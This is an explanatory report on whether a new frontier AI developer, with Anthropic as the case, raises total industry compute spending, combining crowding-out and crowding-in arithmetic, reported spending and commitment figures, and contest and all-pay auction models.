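# Whether an additional frontier AI competitor raises total industry spending

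## What it means for a competitor to raise total spending

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the best available level, which takes enormous amounts of computing hardware. When another company becomes a frontier developer, its spending may add to the industry's total, or it may replace spending that other developers would otherwise have done. The new competitor may also lead existing developers to spend more than they had planned.

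Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a useful case because it started recently and has had to publish its accounts. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, close to $40 billion at an annual rate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a running collection of figures on the industry. (Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers buy or rent to train and run models.) People disagree about how much of that $10 billion the industry would have spent if Anthropic had never existed. Investors, cloud companies and customers might have given nearly the same amount to OpenAI or Google, in which case Anthropic mainly changed which company spent it. But if much of the money would have gone somewhere other than AI, Anthropic made the total larger.

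### What developers buy, and who they are

Most of the hardware is Nvidia's graphics processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Developers use it for research experiments, training new models and inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion in upfront capital expenditure (capex, money spent on long-lived assets) and then only about $0.9 billion a year to operate.

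Developers differ in whether they pay that first sum themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The largest of these companies, which own very large data centres and rent them out, are known as hyperscalers. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips, which their AI laboratories, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, share with the parent companies' other businesses. The table gives median estimates, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), of the computing power the five main developers had in use at the end of 2025. It is measured in equivalents of one H100, an Nvidia chip commonly used as the unit of comparison.

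| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company owns |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company owns |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own data centres |

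Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five companies together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at that date. The rest ran smaller developers' models, recommendation systems for advertising and social media, image and video generators, and other applications. So when Anthropic rents a chip, it doesn't necessarily leave OpenAI with one fewer, because the chip might otherwise have gone to a company that competes with neither of them.

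Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with a handful of colleagues for a new project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. The company is a public benefit corporation, so it is legally required to weigh its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

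### Who pays

Investors initially funded Anthropic's spending. Anthropic (2021) announced a first round of $124 million in May of that year, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Five years later, it raised $65 billion in a single round. But much of the money Anthropic has raised remains unspent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) counted $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand. Using the sum of its funding rounds to measure its effect on industry spending would therefore misstate that effect by a large factor.

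Customers now cover most of Anthropic's running costs. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion, according to the amended prospectus cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion. Compute was probably a little over half of those expenses. Whether Anthropic raises total spending therefore depends on more than its investors. For 2021, it makes sense to ask where they would otherwise have put their money, but for late 2026 it matters at least as much what Anthropic's customers would otherwise have bought, and from whom. OpenAI is the obvious alternative, and it also had plenty of customers. *An update on AI's most important number*, by You and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue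 at over $40 billion in August, up from $13 billion a year earlier.

Lenders pay for equipment that Anthropic will use later. In the largest deal described in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors led by funds under the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion of debt to a company that exists only for this transaction. That company buys racks of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the debt. The chipmaker Broadcom, which gains when more of these racks go into service, has promised to absorb much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. A further $15.2 billion of loans pays for five data centres to house Anthropic's machines. Together the borrowing comes to almost $50 billion, far more than Anthropic itself needed in cash.

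A hyperscaler can invest in an AI company and also sell it compute. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more later, while Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's compute over ten years. Part of Amazon's investment may therefore return to it as payment for compute.

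That $100 billion is a compute commitment, a contract to buy or rent compute over future years. Rijo found about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases in Anthropic's amended prospectus, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. At the third-quarter rate of spending, that sum would cover more than 22 years. It is strong evidence of Anthropic's plans but very weak evidence of how much the industry has spent so far because of Anthropic.

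### Crowding out, crowding in and the net effect

The entrant is the additional developer, and E is what it spends over some period. Its effect on total spending is the difference between what the whole industry spent with the entrant present and what it would have spent in a comparison world without the entrant. That difference equals E plus the change in everyone else's spending, which two opposing forces drive.

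Crowding out happens when rivals spend less because the entrant took capital, hardware or customers they would otherwise have had. The displaced share, d, is the amount by which rivals' spending falls for each dollar the entrant spends. If Anthropic rents a building full of chips that OpenAI would have rented at the same price, d for that deal is 1. If the lenders who financed the deal would otherwise have bought government bonds and the chips would have gone unsold, d is 0.

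Crowding in is a rise in rivals' spending because the entrant gave them reason or means to spend more. Induced spending, r, measures the extra spending by others that each dollar of the entrant's spending causes. A rival might have reason to build a larger data centre because it fears losing its place. An entrant can also give a rival the means. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its competitor xAI (now SpaceXAI), and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. The deal takes chips away from a rival but also gives that rival a large income with which to buy newer ones, so a single contract can raise both d and r.

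Everybody else's spending thus falls by dE and rises by rE, and the net effect on the total is

**Net effect = E − dE + rE = E(1 − d + r)**

Suppose the entrant spends $10 billion (E = 10). For each dollar it spends, others cut 60 cents from their own spending (d = 0.6) and add 10 cents in response to the entrant's presence (r = 0.1). Others therefore cut $6 billion and add $1 billion. Total industry spending rises by 10 × (1 − 0.6 + 0.1) = 5, or $5 billion, which is half of what the entrant spends.

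### The total and the rivals' share of it

Arguments about Anthropic often confuse whether the industry's total spending rose with whether spending by Anthropic's rivals rose. In the example, the total rose by $5 billion while the other companies together spent $5 billion less than they otherwise would have. The total can rise even if every rival spends less.

Others' spending changes by E(r − d), so it rises only when r is larger than d. Total spending rises much more easily because it includes the entrant's own spending, and it stays unchanged only if d = 1 + r. A few invented cases, all with E = $10 billion, show how much the two conditions differ.

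| d | r | Change in others' spending | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | +$3 billion | +$13 billion |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | −$5 billion | +$5 billion |
| 1.0 | 0 | −$10 billion | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | −$10 billion | 0 |
| 1.3 | 0.1 | −$12 billion | −$2 billion |

Evidence that OpenAI or Google held back spending because of Anthropic is not enough to show that Anthropic left the total unchanged. The others would have to have held back as much as Anthropic spent. Anthropic could also have raised the total without a race. Even if it provoked no spending by others, the total rises whenever d is below 1, meaning that the others held back less than Anthropic spent.

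A value of d above 1 means that the entrant reduces other companies' spending by more than it spends itself. Price competition could cause this. If a newcomer forces prices down, the older companies may lose more revenue than the newcomer gains, and then have less to spend on compute. Companies in this market do cut prices. Nolan reported that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026. But cheaper models also attract more use, which requires more chips, so it is hard to say in advance whether price competition would raise or lower total spending.

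Total spending does not change in either of the table's two middle rows, although one has complete displacement and no provocation and the other has slightly more of both. The totals match because only the gap between d and r affects them. Even a perfect measurement of the net effect would therefore not show how much crowding out and crowding in produced it, so each needs separate evidence.

"Less" and "more" here mean compared with the world without the entrant, not with the previous year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. That increase doesn't show whether Anthropic raised or lowered OpenAI's spending. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might have spent $55 billion, which would mean crowding out, or $45 billion, which would mean crowding in. The values of d and r can also change over time. A newcomer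 with $124 million in the bank and a company that spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute could easily have different effects per dollar, so an estimate needs a stated period.

### Why the answer matters, and how to look for it

More compute has driven much of AI's progress so far, as Epoch AI notes, so people who worry about the pace of AI have reason to care whether an additional developer increases the money available for compute. If d is close to 1 and r is close to 0, the industry would have spent about as much without Anthropic. If d is well below 1, Anthropic has added to the spending they worry about. Anthropic's own restraint is unlikely to make the question irrelevant, since Mowshowitz, who shares the worry, interprets its prospectus to mean that it will not slow frontier development unilaterally.

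The analysis starts by choosing a comparison world and setting rules for counting each dollar once, because the same chip can appear in a hyperscaler's capex and again in the rent a developer pays. It then turns to economic research on contests and patent races, and to some models of the AI race in particular, which indicate when rivals respond to a newcomer by spending more and when they pull back. The next step is to test the case of Anthropic. Evidence on whether capital, chips and data centres were scarce bears mainly on d, while the record of rivals' decisions bears mainly on r. Other entrants, in AI and in older industries, provide a check from outside the case. Together, these steps make it possible to put ranges on d and r and work out the net effect.

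## Choosing the world to compare with and counting spending once

The net effect is the difference between total industry spending with the entrant and what the total would have been without it. The second total never happened, so it depends on assumptions about how events would have gone. People who argue about "a world without Anthropic" often have different worlds in mind, which explains part of their disagreement about spending.

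### Four comparison worlds

In the simplest comparison world, the founders stay at OpenAI and Anthropic never exists. In another, Anthropic never exists but a different start-up takes its place. In a third, Anthropic exists but stays small, perhaps as a research company that rents a modest number of chips. In a fourth, Anthropic grows much as it did but turns down one particular deal.

The table uses invented numbers to show how much this choice matters. In the example's actual world, Anthropic spends $20 billion a year and everyone else spends $80 billion, for a total of $100 billion.

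| Comparison world | Anthropic ($ billion) | Others ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) | Net effect ($ billion) | Net effect per dollar of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders stay at OpenAI | 0 | 92 | 92 | +8 | 0.40 |
| Another start-up takes its place | 0 | 97 | 97 | +3 | 0.15 |
| Anthropic stays small | 2 | 88 | 90 | +10 | 0.56 |
| Anthropic declines one $4 billion deal | 17 | 82 | 99 | +1 | 0.33 |

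If the founders stay, OpenAI keeps their skills and attracts much of the money that Anthropic raised, so others spend $12 billion more than they actually did. If a replacement start-up forms, it makes up even more of Anthropic's missing spending. If Anthropic stays small, its investors can put their money elsewhere but its staff remain, and the example assumes that rivals can use less of the money without them. If Anthropic declines the deal, it raises $1 billion from someone else, so E is only $3 billion.

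Learning whether an additional competitor raises total spending requires comparing the actual world with one in which that competitor never existed. In that world, another company may or may not have taken its place, and the top two rows cover these two possibilities. If a replacement had a 30% chance of appearing, the expected net effect in the example would be 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5, or $6.5 billion. The other two rows answer narrower questions about a company's strategy or a single contract. Those answers can help someone decide whether to sign the contract, but they can be badly wrong as estimates of how the company's existence affected total spending.

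### What the founders would have done

The comparison also needs a date when the two worlds diverge. For Anthropic, the natural date is December 2020, when Dario Amodei left OpenAI. Fourteen other researchers eventually followed him, according to Contrary Research. Some of them had led the work on GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020. In the world without Anthropic, these people still work at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

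If they had stayed at OpenAI, they might have raised or lowered its spending. They believed that more compute would keep making models better, which suggests that OpenAI would have bought more of it. But Amodei has said that compute alone does not give a model its values, and a large group with that concern might have slowed some projects.

Critics of Anthropic's founding argue that the same people sped up AI twice, first by scaling up language models at OpenAI and then by starting a competitor. In their view, other companies were reluctant to invest heavily in language models until ChatGPT succeeded in late 2022, so restraint by this small group would have made a real difference. Defenders reply that someone else would soon have built such models anyway, and that a safety-minded company at the frontier can set practices that its rivals feel pressure to copy.

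Much of the critics' case concerns work done before 2021. GPT-3 exists in any comparison world that starts in December 2020, so its influence, however large, can't count towards Anthropic's effect. If ChatGPT persuaded other companies to spend, OpenAI gets most of the credit or blame, unless competition from Anthropic led it to release ChatGPT sooner. The defenders' claim that others would have built the models anyway amounts to saying d is close to 1. Their hope that rivals will copy good practices has no bearing on d or r, because a company could improve everyone's safety practices and still add billions to total spending.

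### Amazon's 2023 investment

In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. It had put in $8 billion by April 2026, according to Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. People who debated the 2023 deal disagreed about where the money would otherwise have gone.

Some thought that without Anthropic there would probably have been no independent company near OpenAI's level, and so no outside laboratory worth Amazon's money. Anthropic could compete because its founders had been responsible for much of OpenAI's success with the GPT models, and very few people had that experience. Others doubted that the shortage of such people was so great an obstacle, since a company with enough money can hire them away from the leading laboratories. They named xAI and Inflection as start-ups that could have taken Amazon's money.

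The response was that Anthropic had itself intensified the race, and that without it xAI and Inflection might not have started, or might not have raised so much so quickly. Those who disagreed thought ChatGPT would have led to both companies anyway. But Inflection started in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't explain its founding, although it may well explain why later investors were enthusiastic. Anthropic may have had some influence on the founding, but the timing isn't evidence that it did.

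The two camps were also comparing the actual world with different alternatives. In one, Anthropic exists but declines Amazon's money. By 2023 it has already intensified the race as much as it was going to, and xAI and Inflection both exist and could receive the money instead. Anthropic's part in their origins matters only in the other alternative, where Anthropic never existed.

Both camps gave little attention to Amazon's other options. It could have spent the $4 billion on its own models, which would count towards d, or on warehouses, which would not. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Google and Microsoft have also made large investments in Anthropic. One of them might have replaced Amazon, in which case refusing the deal would have changed very little besides who invested.

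### Whether strong leaders keep others out

Anthropic may also have discouraged other companies from entering the market. Suppose two developers are well ahead and a third company considers spending $10 billion to catch up. The leaders can respond by cutting prices or releasing improvements they have been holding back. The newcomer would then still be in third place, with little reason for anyone to buy its model, and could go bankrupt. If it foresees this, it won't spend the money. Intel and AMD had a similar hold on computer processors, as did Apple and Google on phone operating systems.

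If this is right, d should include the spending of companies that stayed out because of Anthropic, and could exceed 1. But the argument works only if the leaders have unreleased improvements or profit margins they can cut, and investors might not give tens of billions of dollars to a company that planned to hold back its best products. Chip sellers also gain from having more customers, and some governments will pay for a model of their own because they don't trust anyone else's. OpenAI and Google might also have deterred newcomers without Anthropic, so only the additional deterrence from Anthropic counts.

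The record gives the argument limited support. xAI entered in 2023, when several developers were well ahead of it, and was one of the five main developers by the end of 2025, so strong leaders did not deter it. However, it later rented an entire data centre to Anthropic, which is roughly what one would expect of a company that found catching up harder than it had hoped. Companies that never started have no accounts to examine, so this part of d will remain a guess. It is probably small, given how many large companies kept spending.

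### A ledger for one data centre

After choosing the comparison world, an analyst still has to decide which spending to count. The same computers can appear in a developer's compute bill, a hyperscaler's capex and a list of compute commitments. The overlap is large because the same companies deal with each other in several roles. Forlini notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all suppliers, investors, competitors and customers of Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of one class of its non-voting stock are "primarily strategic business partners".

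Suppose a cloud company builds a data centre for $10 billion, paying $6 billion of that to a chipmaker. Running the data centre costs $0.2 billion a year. The cloud company invests $4 billion in a new developer, which signs a five-year contract to rent the data centre for $3 billion a year. The ledger for the first year looks like this, in billions of dollars.

| Event | Amount in the news | Cost of building and running | Developer's compute bill |
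|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company invests in the developer | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud company builds the data centre | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Chipmaker sells the chips for it | 6 | 0 (part of the 10) | 0 |
| Cloud company runs it for a year | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 (the rent covers it) |
| Developer signs the five-year contract | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer pays the first year's rent | 3 | 0 (pays for the building) | 3 |
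| **Sum** | **38.2** | **10.2** | **3** |

Adding up the announcements gives $38.2 billion for one $10 billion data centre. Either of the other two columns is a valid count, but they measure different things. The cost of building and running the data centre comes mostly at the start, while the compute bill is spread over the years of use. The totals also differ. Over five years the cloud company spends $11 billion and collects $15 billion in rent, and the extra $4 billion covers its interest and profit.

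The investment counts as zero in both columns because it only moves money from one company to another. It may still have caused the spending, since the whole project depended on it if the developer couldn't have paid the rent otherwise and nobody else wanted the building. That would affect how much spending belongs in the comparison world, but adding the $4 billion on top would still be a mistake.

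Counting the same machines twice is a less visible error that can inflate r. An analyst might set E at the developer's $3 billion of rent, add up the $10 billion that the cloud company spent because of the contract, and conclude that each dollar the entrant spent led others to spend more than three. But the $10 billion paid for the machines that the developer rents. If compute bills are the measure, r can include only increases in other developers' bills. If building costs are the measure, E has to be the cost of the entrant's data centres, and r the cost of additional ones built for somebody else.

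Compute bills are the better starting point for Anthropic because it reports them directly in its accounts. Google and Meta pay no rent on their own chips, so their share needs an estimate. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year to operate. If everything in it lasted five years, that would come to about $8.5 billion a year. The buildings last longer, which lowers the yearly cost, but interest raises it. The main weakness of compute bills is that they lag behind construction. A developer that signs a large contract today can set off building work a year or more before its own bill goes up.

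### What Anthropic and OpenAI have spent

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. According to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, its spending has since grown about fourfold a year, while OpenAI's has grown about threefold. The table compares the two companies' compute spending.

| Period | Anthropic ($ billion) | OpenAI ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.433 | |
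| 2024 | | about 7 |
| 2025 | 7.3 | about 17 |
| First nine months of 2026 | 18.8 | |
| All of 2026 | about 29, if the fourth quarter matches the third | about 50 |

Anthropic's 2025 figure is from its draft prospectus, as Parekh (2026) describes it in *AI*, and the figure for the first nine months of 2026 is from Sacra. The evidence for OpenAI is thinner. Longterm Wiki's summary of an Epoch AI analysis divides the 2024 bill into $5 billion for research and development and $2 billion for inference. Epoch AI reports that the 2026 figure is from testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The $17 billion for 2025 is a third of the 2026 figure.

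Before Anthropic's prospectus appeared, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that the company spent $4.1 billion on research and development and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The total was about 7% below the $7.3 billion in the prospectus, so OpenAI's numbers, which still rest on press reports and testimony, may also be reasonably close.

The choice of period changes E greatly when spending grows quickly. Anthropic's bill was about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $5.6 billion in the second and $9.9 billion in the third. Multiplying the third quarter by four gives nearly $40 billion, but the bill for the calendar year is likely to be nearer $29 billion. Comparing the $40 billion with OpenAI's $50 billion for the year would make the two companies look closer in size than they were.

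Part of the recent growth came from higher prices. Anthropic bought $5 billion of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its long-term contracts, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). If long-term contracts for the same chips would have cost a third less, the quarter's total compute bill would have been about $8.2 billion. An entrant that bids up rents can also raise its rivals' bills without adding any chips, which looks like crowding in when measured in dollars. Readers who care about spending because of what the compute can do may also want to check the number of chips.

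Hyperscaler capex is a poor substitute for these bills. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts it at nearly $700 billion for 2026, including money for data centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. The combined 2026 bills of OpenAI and Anthropic come to about a ninth of that, so even a big change in Anthropic's spending could be hard to detect among changes that hyperscalers make for other reasons. Capex also leaves out some equipment that developers will use. In a deal announced in October 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to fund a new company that will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. Dina puts the lease at $63 billion. The new company is not a hyperscaler, so a hyperscaler total would omit its purchases.

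### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Commitments produce the largest numbers, and those numbers vary with what people include.

| Source of the count | Amount ($ billion) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The Information, September 2026 | 517 | Compute deals made in 11 months |
| Forlini, October 2026 | 542–567 | $417 billion of deals, plus capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| Kahn, October 2026 | up to 750 | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases |
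| EconoTimes, November 2026 | 900.9 | All purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute |

The first count is from The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Forlini and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, used the same prospectus and published on the same day, but the two articles' totals differ by nearly $200 billion. The $900.9 billion figure is from the amendment Anthropic filed on 10 November. It is the best of the four counts because it follows the company's own accounting categories.

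Even that total depends on how firm a commitment must be to count. A week earlier, Anthropic reported a slightly lower figure of $895.4 billion, of which $213.8 billion was subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). That figure excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Defensible totals therefore range from about $680 billion to $1.07 trillion.

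Some of the promises are much firmer than others. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Inter Capital describes the original SpaceX contract as worth up to $45 billion, at $1.25 billion a month, but either company can leave with 90 days' notice, so less than $4 billion of it is firm at any time.

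The payment dates matter most for measuring spending. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the total is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Its compute bill is likely to keep rising steeply, since the $70.7 billion is more than three times what it spent on compute in the previous twelve months, but that amount is less than a tenth of the $900.9 billion.

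Commitments can also understate what a company will spend. Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its capacity around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth, so it expects faster growth about nine times out of ten. When demand exceeds that plan, Anthropic has to find more compute at short notice, which can be expensive, as its $5 billion of short-term purchases in one quarter suggests.

### How counting errors show up

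Many of these mistakes leave signs that anyone can check, such as a part that exceeds the whole. For example, Kahn says Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute for research and development in the first half of 2026, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts the company's entire compute and infrastructure expense for those six months at $8.945 billion. Kahn's figure probably includes other research costs, such as salaries.

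Chip sales provide a check on industry-wide spending totals, because a chipmaker sells each new chip once, however many companies later finance it, house it or rent it. One can take an estimate of spending on new data centres, subtract buildings, power equipment and everything else that isn't a chip, and compare the remainder with AI chip sales, which Epoch AI tracks in a database. If the remainder is well above sales, the estimate has probably counted some chips twice, and if it is well below, some buyers are missing, such as the new company that will lease Broadcom's chips to Anthropic. The check works for the cost of building data centres but not for rent, because this year's rent also pays for chips sold in earlier years.

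Shares of the world's compute can show the same error. Five hyperscalers own over two-thirds of it, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Adding the two shares would leave between 3% and 13% for every other cloud company, government and business. The sum counts some compute twice, because the hyperscalers own much of what OpenAI and Anthropic use.

To check whether a total mistakenly includes investments, one can change the investment while keeping the machines the same. If the cloud company in the ledger had invested $8 billion instead of $4 billion, and the developer had kept the extra money in the bank, the sum of the announcements would have risen to $42.2 billion. A correct count of spending would not have changed, because there would have been no additional chips.

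A total that counts commitments as spending tends to jump when lawyers file documents. Anthropic's total rose by $5.5 billion between its amendments of 2 and 10 November, more than half of what it spent on compute in the whole third quarter. The company is unlikely to have used that much computing in eight days.

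## What contest and patent-race theory predicts

Even a correct count of spending can't establish what Anthropic's rivals would have spent without Anthropic. Economists have studied similar questions since the 1960s using models of contests, in which several parties spend money to win a prize and the losers can't get their money back. Lawsuits, lobbying and patent races fit that description, and the competition to build the best AI model roughly fits it too. Economists can use a contest model to calculate how much each firm would spend with and without an additional competitor, which gives d − r. In many of these models, total spending rises when a firm enters, although the existing firms spend less. A few plausible changes to the assumptions reverse one or both results.

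### Equal firms and a fixed prize

In the contest that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending. If the firm spends x and all firms together spend X, its chance is x/X. Its expected profit from competing for a prize worth V is

**Vx/X − x**

Corchón notes in *The theory of contests* that x/X can also be the fraction of the prize that the firm receives, so the contest doesn't need a single winner. For AI developers, the prize would then be the industry's future profits before subtracting compute costs, divided among them.

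A firm keeps spending as long as each extra dollar brings in more than a dollar. One more dollar raises its share by (X − x)/X², so it stops when V(X − x)/X² = 1. With n identical firms, X = nx, and the condition becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1. Each firm spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend V(n − 1)/n. The table applies these formulas to a prize of $600 billion.

| Number of firms | Spending per firm ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) | d − r for the last firm to enter | Rise in the total per dollar that firm spends |
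|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| 2 | 150 | 300 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 133 | 400 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 113 | 450 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 96 | 480 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

When a third firm joins, it spends $133 billion. The two older firms each cut their spending from $150 billion to $133 billion, a combined reduction of $33 billion, so d − r = 33/133 = 0.25. Total spending still rises by $100 billion.

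The older firms cut back because the newcomer makes their last dollars earn less. With two firms, the last dollar each one spends earns a dollar. If a third firm spends $133 billion and the others don't react, the last dollar each of them spends earns about 91 cents. They therefore reduce their spending until the last dollar earns a dollar again.

Entry affects a monopolist very differently. A firm with no rivals can win the prize by spending almost nothing. When a second firm enters, the monopolist has to spend $150 billion, as much as the newcomer does. Crowding in is strongest when the entrant ends a monopoly, and it weakens quickly after that. When n firms become n + 1, total spending rises by (n + 1)/n² for each dollar the newcomer spends, which is always positive but becomes small when there are many firms.

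Diminishing returns don't change this pattern. Corchón gives a version in which a firm's chance of winning depends on its spending raised to a power, ε, which is below 1 if doubling the budget less than doubles the firm's weight in the contest. Every firm's spending is then multiplied by ε, so d − r stays the same.

If the five main developers at the end of 2025 had been equal, and Anthropic had been the last to join, each dollar it spent would have raised total industry spending by 31 cents. The five were actually far from equal. The estimate also assumes that anyone can buy any amount of compute at a constant price, so the older firms cut back only because they expect a smaller share of the prize. Any shortage of chips or capital would make them cut back more, which would increase d.

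### Strong and weak entrants

Some developers get more useful compute per dollar than others, perhaps because they have better software or cheaper chips. Suppose a leader pays $1 billion for each unit of compute and a weaker firm pays $2 billion. Each firm's chance of winning now depends on its share of the compute, which can differ from its share of the spending. In Corchón's solution, the firms together buy V(m − 1)/C units, where V is the prize, m is the number of firms that take part, and C is the sum of their unit costs. For a prize of $600 billion, that is 600 × 1/3 = 200 units. The leader buys about 133 units and the weaker firm about 67, so each spends about $133 billion, but the leader has a two-in-three chance of winning.

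If an entrant joins with a unit cost of 1, the same as the leader's, the weaker firm drops out. A firm takes part only if its unit cost times (m − 1) is less than C. With all three firms in the contest, m − 1 is 2 and C is 4, and the weaker firm's unit cost of 2 gives a product of 4, which is not less than C. The leader and the entrant then spend $150 billion each. The entrant's spending and the leader's extra $17 billion exceed the $133 billion the weaker firm was spending, so total spending rises from $267 billion to $300 billion. Per dollar of the entrant's spending, the spending lost from the weaker firm (d) is 0.89 and the leader's increase (r) is 0.11.

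The result changes with the entrant's strength, as the table shows for the same two older firms.

| Entrant's unit cost | Leader ($ billion) | Weaker firm ($ billion) | Entrant ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) | Total compute (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | 133 | 133 | | 267 | 200 |
| 2 | 144 | 96 | 96 | 336 | 240 |
| 1 | 150 | 0 | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 0 | 133 | 267 | 400 |
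| 0.25 | 96 | 0 | 96 | 192 | 480 |

A mediocre entrant raises total spending more than an excellent one does. The mediocre entrant, with a unit cost of 2, prompts the leader to spend more and leaves the weaker firm in the contest. An entrant twice as efficient as the leader replaces the weaker firm and spends the same amount, so total spending stays the same. An even more efficient one reduces total spending by $75 billion. The amount of compute rises in every case, even when total spending falls.

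The leader in the example reacts differently from the weaker firm because it starts with two-thirds of the compute. In a Tullock contest, when rivals add a little compute, a firm buys more if it has over half of the total and less if it has under half. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 28% of the compute that Epoch AI attributed to the five main developers, and none of the others had more. If compute shares are a fair guide to the developers' prospects and the prize stayed the same, each developer should have responded to more competition by buying less compute. The reaction could have been different in 2021, when fewer companies were trying to build frontier models.

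### When the biggest spender always wins

In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder takes the whole prize and everyone pays their own bid, so a weaker firm can't win by luck as it can in a Tullock contest. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*, used such an auction to show that a politician might collect more money by excluding the lobbyist who values a favour most. Adding that lobbyist can therefore lower total spending.

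Suppose two bidders each value a prize at 5, and both must pay their bids even if they lose. Neither can settle on a fixed bid, since the other would bid slightly more. Each therefore bids at random between 0 and 5, averaging 2.5, and together they pay an average of 5. If a third bidder who values the prize at 10 joins, the newcomer never has to bid more than 5 and still averages 2.5. One of the original bidders drops out, and the other bids nothing half of the time and otherwise bids at random between 0 and 5, averaging 1.25. The expected total falls from 5 to 3.75. The original bidders pay 3.75 less and the newcomer pays 2.5, so d − r is 3.75/2.5, or 1.5.

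Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, proved that this kind of auction has a range of equilibria, meaning sets of strategies from which no bidder gains by departing alone. In the example, 3.75 is the highest expected total in that range, so the total falls in every equilibrium. If both weaker bidders stay active and use the same strategy, the paper's formulas give about 3.62. The paper also proved that when all the bidders value the prize equally, the expected total equals the value of the prize, however many of them take part. A third bidder who valued the prize at 5 would therefore have left the total at 5.

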